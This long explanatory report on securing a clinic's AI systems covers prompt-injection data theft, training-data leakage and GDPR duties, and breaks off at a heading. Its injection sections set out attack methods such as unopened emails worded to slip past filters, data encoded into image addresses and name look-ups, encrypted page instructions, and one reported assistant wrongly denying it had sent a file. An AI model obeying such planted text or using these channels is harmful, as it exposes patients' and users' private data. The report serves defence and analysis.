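An injected instruction can make an assistant disclose personal data only if the assistant can access such data and pass them on. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The clinic's assistant meets all three because it searches patient records, reads mail from anyone and can send messages.

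An assistant that can't send email may still be able to disclose data. Software loads a picture or web page by requesting its address from a server, and that address can contain text. If an injection gets the assistant to write a patient's name and diagnosis into an address on the attacker's server, the server receives both as soon as the software makes the request, even if the picture or page doesn't exist. If the assistant puts the address in its answer as a link, the data is sent when somebody clicks it. An attacker who is using the assistant directly can simply read the data in its answer.

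### Removing one condition

If the clinic cut off the assistant's access to patient records and old mail, a malicious email could still hijack the assistant, but the assistant would have little to disclose. It could still answer questions about opening hours and pass messages to the right department, but it could no longer tell a patient when her appointment is or compare a referral with her history.

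The clinic could instead keep untrusted content away from the assistant and let it work only on text written by staff. The assistant could then find a blood test and send it to a colleague, but it could not summarise the morning's mail or look anything up on the web. Exposure to untrusted content is also the hardest condition to remove completely, because outsiders' text ends up in internal systems. Patient records, for example, contain many letters from other hospitals. Willison describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a customer's support email automatically became a ticket in a company's internal tracker, where a programmer's AI assistant read it and followed the instructions inside.

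If the clinic removes every way of sending data out, the assistant can still read all the mail and records, write summaries for a doctor and draft replies. Staff have to send the replies themselves, and the assistant can't open web pages or display external images. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by removing it.

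Removing one condition prevents data theft but not other attacks. An injected instruction could still make an assistant with no outside connection enter a false allergy in a medical record. Using separate assistants for mail and records may not help either, because the mail assistant could include the attacker's instructions in an email summary it passes to the records assistant.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make it disclose this material by sending an employee a single email. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

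Attackers emailed an employee instructions meant for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed them because the attackers had worded them like an ordinary request to a human reader. The employee did not need to open the email for the attack to work. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search retrieved the email together with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive details from the documents and wrote them into the address of a picture in its answer.

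Two more defences should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed one way of writing them, and the employee's program automatically tried to load the picture. A browser rule allowed pictures only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on demand. The service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attackers' server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most a broken picture.

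Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025. Both companies published the details on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known cases of the flaw being exploited against customers. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

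Before EchoLeak, Willison had listed fourteen reports of attacks that used prompt injection to extract data from products in use, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Reddy and Gujral therefore seem to overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case. The attack required only that an outsider know one employee's email address and that the employee later ask Copilot a question.

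### Cases from 2026

ChatGPT can run programs on a user's files in an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that programs in this environment could still look up the numerical address for a website's name, which sends a request through outside servers. An attacker who controlled one of those servers could receive data hidden in the name being looked up.

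The victim had to paste in a prompt from the attacker, perhaps one advertised as a productivity trick, or use a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. In the researchers' demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results to a customised "personal doctor". The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, which can reveal more than the raw results. ChatGPT answered no when the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere.

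Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. A link could open Copilot with a request already filled in and run it immediately, so one click gave the attacker the same powers as the user. Copilot could then search a connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address and fetch that address. In one test, the researchers extracted a password from an email. They had discovered the undocumented link option by repeatedly asking Copilot why such a link would not work. A second weakness let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they remained even after the user changed passwords. The United Nations University gives the severity as 8.8.

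The attack on xAI's chatbot Grok started with a request to summarise a web page. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. These instructions look like meaningless characters to a filter that only reads text. Grok decrypted them in its own code environment and followed them, apparently because it treated output from its own tools as more trustworthy than a stranger's page. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) gives a success rate of roughly 40% in about 20 attempts, so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

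On 3 December, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the employee didn't have to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the data got out. In one attack, Microsoft's Bing service fetched a picture whose address contained the data. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing then opened. The third broke out of the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code.

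| Flaw | Found by | Data that could leave | What the user had to do | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's code environment | Check Point Research | Messages, uploaded files, the model's conclusions | Paste a prompt or use a customised ChatGPT | 20 February 2026 | None reported |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Varonis | Connected email, files and calendar; chat history; saved memories | Click a link | 18 August 2026, after a report in December 2025 | Varonis saw no evidence of any |
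| Grok | Adversa AI | Name, approximate location, subscription, current chat | Ask for a summary of a web page | Still reproducible on 19 August 2026, after a report on 3 June | None reported |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Confidential work data | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |

The researchers who found the Grok and ReLeak attacks call them "zero-click". Victims still had to use the assistant, but they did nothing a careful person would avoid. Training staff not to click suspicious links could have helped against CoSnitch but would not have helped against the other two.

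Repair times varied widely. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. It fixed ReLeak's code flaw within two months of the first reports and the other two flaws by mid-November. OpenAI had found the underlying problem in ChatGPT before Check Point reported it.

### Flaws and victims

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks on their own accounts or test data, and none of the reports on them identifies a victim. The security companies that found the flaws have reason to stress the danger because they have products to sell, but Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed most of the flaws by fixing them. Many people used the affected products, but the fixes do not show whether criminals also found the flaws.

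A statement that there is no known exploitation is only as reliable as the records behind it. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could search its logs for signs of EchoLeak, but a customer would have far fewer records to check. Varonis notes that a theft through CoSnitch looks like any other web request from Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar problem with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A malicious email made the agent send inbox data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might never have appeared in records kept by the user's browser or employer.

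Criminals have used AI assistants to search computers they had already infected. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for programmers. The malware started any AI coding assistants it found, with their permission checks turned off, and had them list files likely to contain secrets. It also published victims' stolen credentials on GitHub. The assistants' instructions came from malware that could have searched the disk itself, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker's only access was through the email.

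The evidence up to December 2026 shows convincingly that outsiders could have obtained personal data through these assistants, but it gives little indication of how often this happened. The clinic would be unwise to assume that the risk has been measured and found to be low just because no victims are known.

### Less access and more questions

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An assistant usually has all the access of the person it works for, and EchoLeak used those permissions. A doctor at the clinic may be allowed to open 20,000 records, but the assistant needs only one to answer a letter about one patient. If the software opens only that record, a successful injection exposes one record instead of 20,000.

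This limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make one less likely. It also rules out some useful work, such as finding every patient who takes a recalled medicine. The clinic could do that work in a separate session that reads no outside mail.

Another safeguard is to ask the user before sending data out. When a customised ChatGPT tries to contact an outside service, a dialog shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. Check Point's attack avoided the dialog because neither the software nor the model treated a name look-up as sending data. In May 2026 Willison described a similar gap in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agent could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, pictures in it could send data to an attacker.

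Confirmation also works only if users read what they are approving. A nurse who approves eighty messages a day will probably stop reading them closely, and even if she did read them, she couldn't tell what data was encoded in a web address. Confirmation requests are more useful if they are rare and specific, for example "Send Mr Weber's blood test to an address the clinic has never used?"

### Lists of permitted destinations

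An outbound allow-list permits connections to named destinations and blocks everything else. Ordinary software enforces the list, so an email that manipulates the model can't override it. Willison has collected several cases in which such a list worked as written and data still leaked through a permitted destination.

- The email assistant Superhuman could load pictures from a Google address that also hosted Google Forms. An injection sent the contents of dozens of emails, including medical ones, to an attacker's form.
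- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service. Researchers had it upload a user's files there, but into an attacker's account.
- Salesforce's list still included a website name that had expired. Researchers bought the name and received customers' data.

These lists named sites whose owners the vendor trusted, but in the first two cases anyone could open an account on the site and receive data there. The clinic would do better to list individual recipients, such as the hospital's referral address, than a whole email provider.

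Restricting which addresses an assistant can open can also fail. Claude's web tool could not open an address that the model had composed, which blocked the usual method of writing data into the address. But it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following the links. Each visit revealed one letter. The attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it already knew of the weakness, and has since stopped the tool from following such links.

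### Tracking where data came from

Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text as having no authority, but a model can still follow instructions in the marked text. A stricter design uses ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from and block certain combinations, whatever the model writes.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts values from the untrusted text but has no tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program and checks every action against a policy.

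Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's assistant to send Mr Weber's latest blood test to the address in the hospital's letter. Without seeing the letter, the first model writes four steps: find the letter, extract the address, fetch the test, and send it. The second model extracts the address. An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a fifth step that sends all the other records, because the first model wrote the steps before the second model read the letter.

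The letter can still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value v a set of sources S(v) and a set of permitted readers R(v). When the program combines two values a and b, the result gets

S = S(a) ∪ S(b) and R = R(a) ∩ R(b).

A value derived from two others has the sources of both and only the readers permitted for both. A summary of two patients' records may therefore go only to someone entitled to see both. Before sending a value, the interpreter checks that the recipient is one of its permitted readers. If the hospital's registered address is a permitted reader of Mr Weber's test and the address in the letter differs, the interpreter stops and can ask the doctor.

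On AgentDojo, the task set Meta used to test its filters, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantees cover only what the program does with data, so a dishonest letter can still produce a misleading summary. Some information can also leak indirectly, for example through the number of requests a program makes, much as a sequence of permitted clicks revealed a name to Paul's site.

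*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the same idea to an agent that plans as it goes. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy they are. Once the agent has read an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks sensitive actions. Applied strictly, this would stop the clinic's assistant from doing much after the first email of the day. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in a hidden variable that the agent can pass along without reading. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model returns the answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. On AgentDojo, this let the agent complete a wider range of tasks securely than labels alone would allow.

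Both designs depend on someone writing the right policy. If the clinic's policy makes every address at a large email provider a permitted reader, the interpreter will send a blood test to a stranger's account there.

The tasks CaMeL can't complete include those in which outside text has to determine the steps, such as "do what this email asks". At the clinic, one such task is handling the hospital letter that asks for a scan and the last blood test. CaMeL is designed to stop outside text from determining the assistant's actions, so it can't plan those steps from the letter. The doctor would have to read the letter and ask for the scan and the test herself.

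## Queries that reveal personal data from training

An assistant's model keeps what it learned from patient records in training, even if the assistant can no longer access such records. An outsider may recover some of it with the right queries, while the system works normally and answers every query correctly. This harms the people whose data the developer trained on, who may never have used the system. The clinic's photo classifier learned from pictures of real patients' moles. Suppose the clinic has also fine-tuned the assistant's language model (trained it further) on old letters to patients.

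### Four kinds of attack

In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a photo of a mole, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and wants the rest. For example, they may know a man's age and medicines and try to find out whether he has been diagnosed with depression. In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets a model to output passages of its training text word for word.

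Model inversion produces an input that is typical of a class, so it usually recovers features of a group rather than an individual record. In face recognition, however, each class is one person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that an attacker with a name and access to such a model could reconstruct a recognisable face by adjusting an image until the model gave that name a high confidence score. The clinic's "suspicious" class covers many patients, so inverting it would probably produce an image of a generic mole that identifies nobody.

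*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general kind of leak, and attribute inference and extraction as stronger attacks. Attribute inference is hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction. A model that has learned which medicines people with depression take will often guess correctly about a patient whose record it never received. Such guesses reveal something from the training data only if the model is more accurate for people in that data than for similar people outside it.

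### The likelihood-ratio test

Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so in the simplest membership attack, the attacker picks a threshold and assumes that every record with a lower loss was in the training data. But loss also depends on how difficult the example is. A clear photo of an ordinary mole gets a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a photo of a rare tumour may get a high loss even if it did.

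Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solved this by testing each record against its own standard. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the target photo and half without. Each model gives some confidence p in the photo's correct label, which the attacker rescales to

φ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the photo and another to those that did not, queries the real model, and computes

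Λ = (height of the "in" curve at φ) / (height of the "out" curve at φ).

Suppose the "in" curve is centred at 4 (a confidence of about 98%) and the "out" curve at 2 (about 88%), and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the clinic's classifier is 97% confident, φ is about 3.5 and Λ is about 2.6, which means that confidence is about 2.6 times as likely from a model that trained on the photo as from one that did not. The attacker counts the photo as a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

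Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge such attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right 50.05% of the time. An attack that does very slightly better than chance for everybody can be right just as often, but only the first one violates anyone's privacy. On CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of photos it was most confident about, only 48% were in the training data.

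The researchers therefore fixed the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly counted as members, at a very low level and measured the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack finds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack, LiRA, found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack they tested and almost none for the loss attack.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a newer method that improves the true-positive rate by more than 25% at low false-positive rates. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that much of LiRA's advantage disappears when developers take standard precautions against overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training examples).

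### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attacker has mole photos of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom (1%) were in the classifier's training data. The attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 others, so the chance that a flagged person is a member is

100 / (100 + 99) ≈ 50%.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would wrongly flag 990 people, and the chance that a flagged person is a member would fall to 9%. The starting probability matters just as much. If the attacker already had reason to think that half of the people were members, a positive result at the original error rates would mean a 99% chance of membership. A negative result reveals almost nothing, because the attack misses 900 of the 1,000 members.

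Membership reveals different things depending on whose photos the developers collected. If they used photos from all the clinic's patients, a positive result suggests that the person has been to a skin clinic. If they used only patients with a confirmed melanoma, it suggests that the person has had cancer. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the second kind, a model that predicts from blood tests whether a cancer treatment will work.

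At 50%, the attacker has a strong suspicion but no proof. An insurer might still act on it, and would then turn down about as many people who were never in the data as people who were. The attacker also needs the photo, which a former partner might have or the patient might have posted on a forum to ask for advice.

### The patients an average hides

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for individual patients in seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then calculated, for every record, how well the likelihood-ratio test separates the models that trained on it from those that did not:

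AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

μ and σ are the centre and standard deviation of each curve, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve used in randomized smoothing. The AUC (area under the curve) is 0.5 if the attack does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. For the mole photo above, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

Across all records, the attacks scored close to chance, but in every dataset they worked almost perfectly on a few patients. The number of such patients grew with model size. One dataset of 16,523 skin photos has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each photo as a separate patient. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on none of these patients with the smallest model, but on one in ten with a much larger model that also diagnosed better.

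Records from small groups were often the easiest to identify. In the mammogram dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only to estimate breast density and were given no labels for tumours. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable records.

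These figures are for a well-equipped attacker. The researchers also tried an attack that needed few resources on two public chest X-ray models, with one public model as the only reference, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these results may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Still, a clinic that measured only the attack's average success would miss the patients at greatest risk. Hardening the classifier against evasion can also make it leak more about its training data.

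### Membership in language models

Several early successes against language models turned out to result from flaws in the tests. One widely used test took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team trained a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their words, without access to the language model. The program found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack on the same test.

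*CheckMIABench* avoids this by testing a model partway through training. It uses texts the model has already processed as members and texts still to come as non-members. Because developers shuffle the texts beforehand, the two groups don't differ in date or style. None of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above chance against models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

These attacks did not use reference models, which take a great deal of compute to train for language. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. With these reference models, LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had gone through its training text once, as is common for large models. Repetition raised the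 AUC considerably, from 0.620 to 0.744 for one small model when it was trained twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the best-controlled experiment so far. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of the initial training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose one at random to insert into the training text. The institute had trained its own model on the same text without the insertions, so that model served as an almost perfect reference.

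For documents inserted once, the comparison with a reference gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of the candidates were members, a candidate that tested positive would have less than a 4% chance of being one. Real attackers don't have such a reference, and attacks without any reference performed close to chance.

The evidence that a model trained on a text is much stronger when the text occurs repeatedly or when the attacker has many texts. The test identified most training documents once they had occurred between four and eight times. With 13 pairs of similar documents, one inserted into the training data and the other held out, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. It is therefore hard to show that a large model trained on a patient's single forum post, but it may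 be easier to show that it trained on her long-running blog about her illness.

### Getting the text itself

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, a 2026 study, distinguishes three ways to make a model produce personal data, based on what the attacker supplies. The attacker may give the exact words that preceded the item in training, something associated with the person (such as their name), or only a general request (such as for phone numbers). The general request is the most worrying because the attacker needs to know nothing about the victim. Results from prompts with the exact preceding words can overstate the danger, since those words may make the answer easy to guess.

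*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attackers extracted hundreds of passages, some of them sensitive, from language models, and that researchers have since reconstructed some books almost completely from models with public parameters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial models. In most cases, the researchers extracted near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced training text without a jailbreak. A well-known book probably occurs many times in the training data, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private letter that occurs once.

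In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 hospital records to diagnose diseases. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, a US legal category. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. Memorisation increased with the length of the input, so an attacker who already has part of a record is likely to get more. In other tests, models fine-tuned for a new task retained up to 87% of the content they had previously memorised from medical texts.

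Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found much less leakage. Their model had trained on the coded histories of 228,508 patients and predicted what would happen next. They chose 300 patients diagnosed with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it. They gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data, leaving out the depression, and generated 20 continuations. At the model's best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients with no such diagnosis, so an attacker would have learned very little about any one patient.

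Stibbe and colleagues checked that they could detect memorisation by training another model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each history. It recovered the labels of its training patients with an AUC of only 0.549, while a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients recovered them almost perfectly. The amount of data probably explains part of the contrast with the results of Li and colleagues, who used far fewer records, but one team studied written notes and the other medical codes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The clinic's assistant was fine-tuned on a modest number of letters, which makes it more like the models that leaked training data.

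Deleting repeated text would help the clinic only partly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. Doctors' letters often repeat a patient's history with small changes. The clinic also cannot simply look for the most frequent items, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency was a poor predictor of which personal details a model revealed.

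A developer has to test for extraction and membership separately. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect that it was in the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

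Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) allows a slight chance that the guarantee fails. *An end-to-end framework for private DGA detection as a service* notes that developers usually choose a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

The inequality limits membership inference. If S is the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member", the left side is the true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most e² × 0.1% = 0.74% of members if ε is 2. In the example with 100,000 people, someone the attack identifies as a member would then have at most a 7% chance of being one, down from 50%. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that finds practically every member at that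 false-positive rate, although the model may still resist known attacks.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training steps. For each example, the program computes the gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, so that no single record can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined gradients before adjusting the parameters.

The noise also hides useful detail. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that performance can remain clinically acceptable with ε around 10 but often falls substantially with ε around 1. Only a minority of the studies checked whether performance fell more for some groups of patients, and several of those found that it did. The best-known language model trained with differential privacy is Google's VaultGemma, which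 has a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests on about a million training samples detected no memorisation.

| Task and measure | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos, accuracy | 69% | 61% at ε = 10, about 43% at ε = 3 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% at ε = 10, 81.6% at ε = 1 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
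| Chest X-rays, AUC of the diagnosis | 90% | 87% at ε = 7.9, 84% at ε = 0.5 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Choosing the right ending for a text (HellaSwag), score | 61.0 | 39.1 at ε = 2 | *VaultGemma* |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), score | 39.8 | 11.2 at ε = 2 | *VaultGemma* |

The skin photos are the closest match to the clinic's classifier and show one of the largest losses. The last two rows somewhat overstate the loss because the comparison model, Gemma 3, is newer and had a better training recipe.

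The guarantee also covers only what the developer counts as one record. For VaultGemma this is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. Seven copies weaken the guarantee for that document from ε = 2 to about ε = 14, which is very weak. Knolle and colleagues observed the same problem in medical data, where the attack's success against some patients with several records exceeded the limit for a single record. The clinic would need to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's photos together.

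### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If the clinic's classifier were anonymous, the clinic could give it to other hospitals without treating the model itself as patient data. In 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of such data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

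The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both assessments must take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology. The Board gives no percentage for "insignificant", but its slides from the following year paraphrase it as "very unlikely" (EDPB, 2025).

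The likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. An average success rate close to chance is therefore not enough if the attack works almost perfectly on one patient in ten.

The Board lists attacks that a developer's tests could cover: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities should also look at how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy in training, and what it documented. If an authority can't confirm from this that the measures were effective, it may find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

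The Board leaves the authorities to decide case by case. It says they may demand less testing for an internal model that only employees can use than for a public one. The clinic's classifier might therefore be anonymous on the dermatologists' own computers but not on a public upload page. Hiding the confidence score would make the likelihood-ratio test harder to run through the page, but the clinic couldn't rely on that alone, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure of it.

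If outsiders are reasonably likely to have patients' photos, the risk from an attack that finds 10% of members with few false alarms seems hard to call insignificant. If not, the clinic has a better case, though it would still have to rule out the other attacks. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, and the Board's examples include one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

### Whether parameters can be personal data

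Some people object that a model's parameters are never personal data. They argue that a model is a file of numbers, with no record for any individual patient. Training on one letter about a patient changes a great many parameters slightly, and every other letter changes them too, so no single number relates to one person. When the model writes a patient's name and diagnosis, it is predicting likely words, and the result may be false. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued along these lines in a discussion paper in July 2024. The developers of VaultGemma also deny that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, although they accept that it can sometimes generate such data.

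The Board agrees that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilities. But it points out that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. A compressed file of patient letters, for example, is not anonymous just because the names in it are unreadable. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and if someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

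The Board's argument is stronger where a model reproduces a passage that it could not have predicted from general patterns, as some of the fine-tuned medical models appear to have done. The objection is more convincing for the model that Stibbe and colleagues tested. Its predictions about depression were no more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so they seem to reflect what is common among patients rather than the contents of any one record. The Board also counts inaccurate data that someone infers from a model, but a model can produce a false statement about a person whose data was never used to train it. Comparing a model's outputs about people in the training data with its outputs about other people would help to distinguish the two situations, and authorities remain free under the Opinion to ask for this comparison.

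## The legal duty to secure personal data against such attacks

The clinic's records, letters and photos are personal data, whatever the legal status of a model's parameters, and the GDPR requires the clinic to keep them secure. Under Article 5(1)(f), a controller must process personal data in a way that ensures "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorised use and accidental loss. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2).

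Article 32 turns the principle into a duty for both controllers and processors. Their security measures must match the risk to people, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. They must also consider the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The article's examples include encryption, available and resilient systems, and regular testing. It does not mention AI, but it covers attacks of any kind. An email that stalls the clinic's assistant threatens availability, and one that makes it send blood test results to a stranger threatens confidentiality.

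The state of the art can change within months. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, injections succeeded far less often against a model from July 2026 than against one from May. A clinic that chose its assistant carefully in May could be well behind the state of the art by autumn. Article 24 requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary.

The cost of a security measure matters in relation to the risk it reduces. Adversarial training is expensive, and a small clinic could reasonably decide it can't afford it. Letting the assistant's answers load images from any website would be much harder to justify, because blocking those images costs almost nothing.

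Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". The controller must build the principles of data protection into a system both when choosing it and when using it, and the default settings must limit the data to what is necessary for each purpose. If an injection gets past a filter, the controller may have to show under Article 32 that the filter was good enough, and explain under Article 25 why the assistant could open 20,000 records to answer a letter about one patient.

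### An argument for a ban

Someone could argue from these duties that the clinic may not use such systems at all:

1. A controller may process personal data only with appropriate security.
2. No known defence stops every adaptive attacker.
3. Security that some attacker can defeat is not appropriate.
4. Therefore, AI systems that attackers can fool may not handle personal data.

It is easy to leave out the claim that beatable security is never appropriate, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

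The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data. There is good evidence that no defence can keep every adaptive attacker from fooling a model. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they attacked, and the guarantees of randomized smoothing cover only tiny changes to a photo. The case is weaker that no defence can keep such attackers from the data, because an assistant that can't send anything out can't email a record to a stranger, even if an injection has completely fooled it.

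Such barriers also fail when someone overlooks a channel or writes the wrong policy, so the claim is still a sensible basis for planning. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance on AI agents from Spain's data-protection authority, advises controllers to assume that complex systems will fail at some point and to design them so that failures do little harm.

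The argument fails because it claims that security is never appropriate if it can be beaten. If this were true, the clinic could not use email or give nurses passwords either. The EU's highest court has also rejected that claim.

### The Bulgarian tax agency

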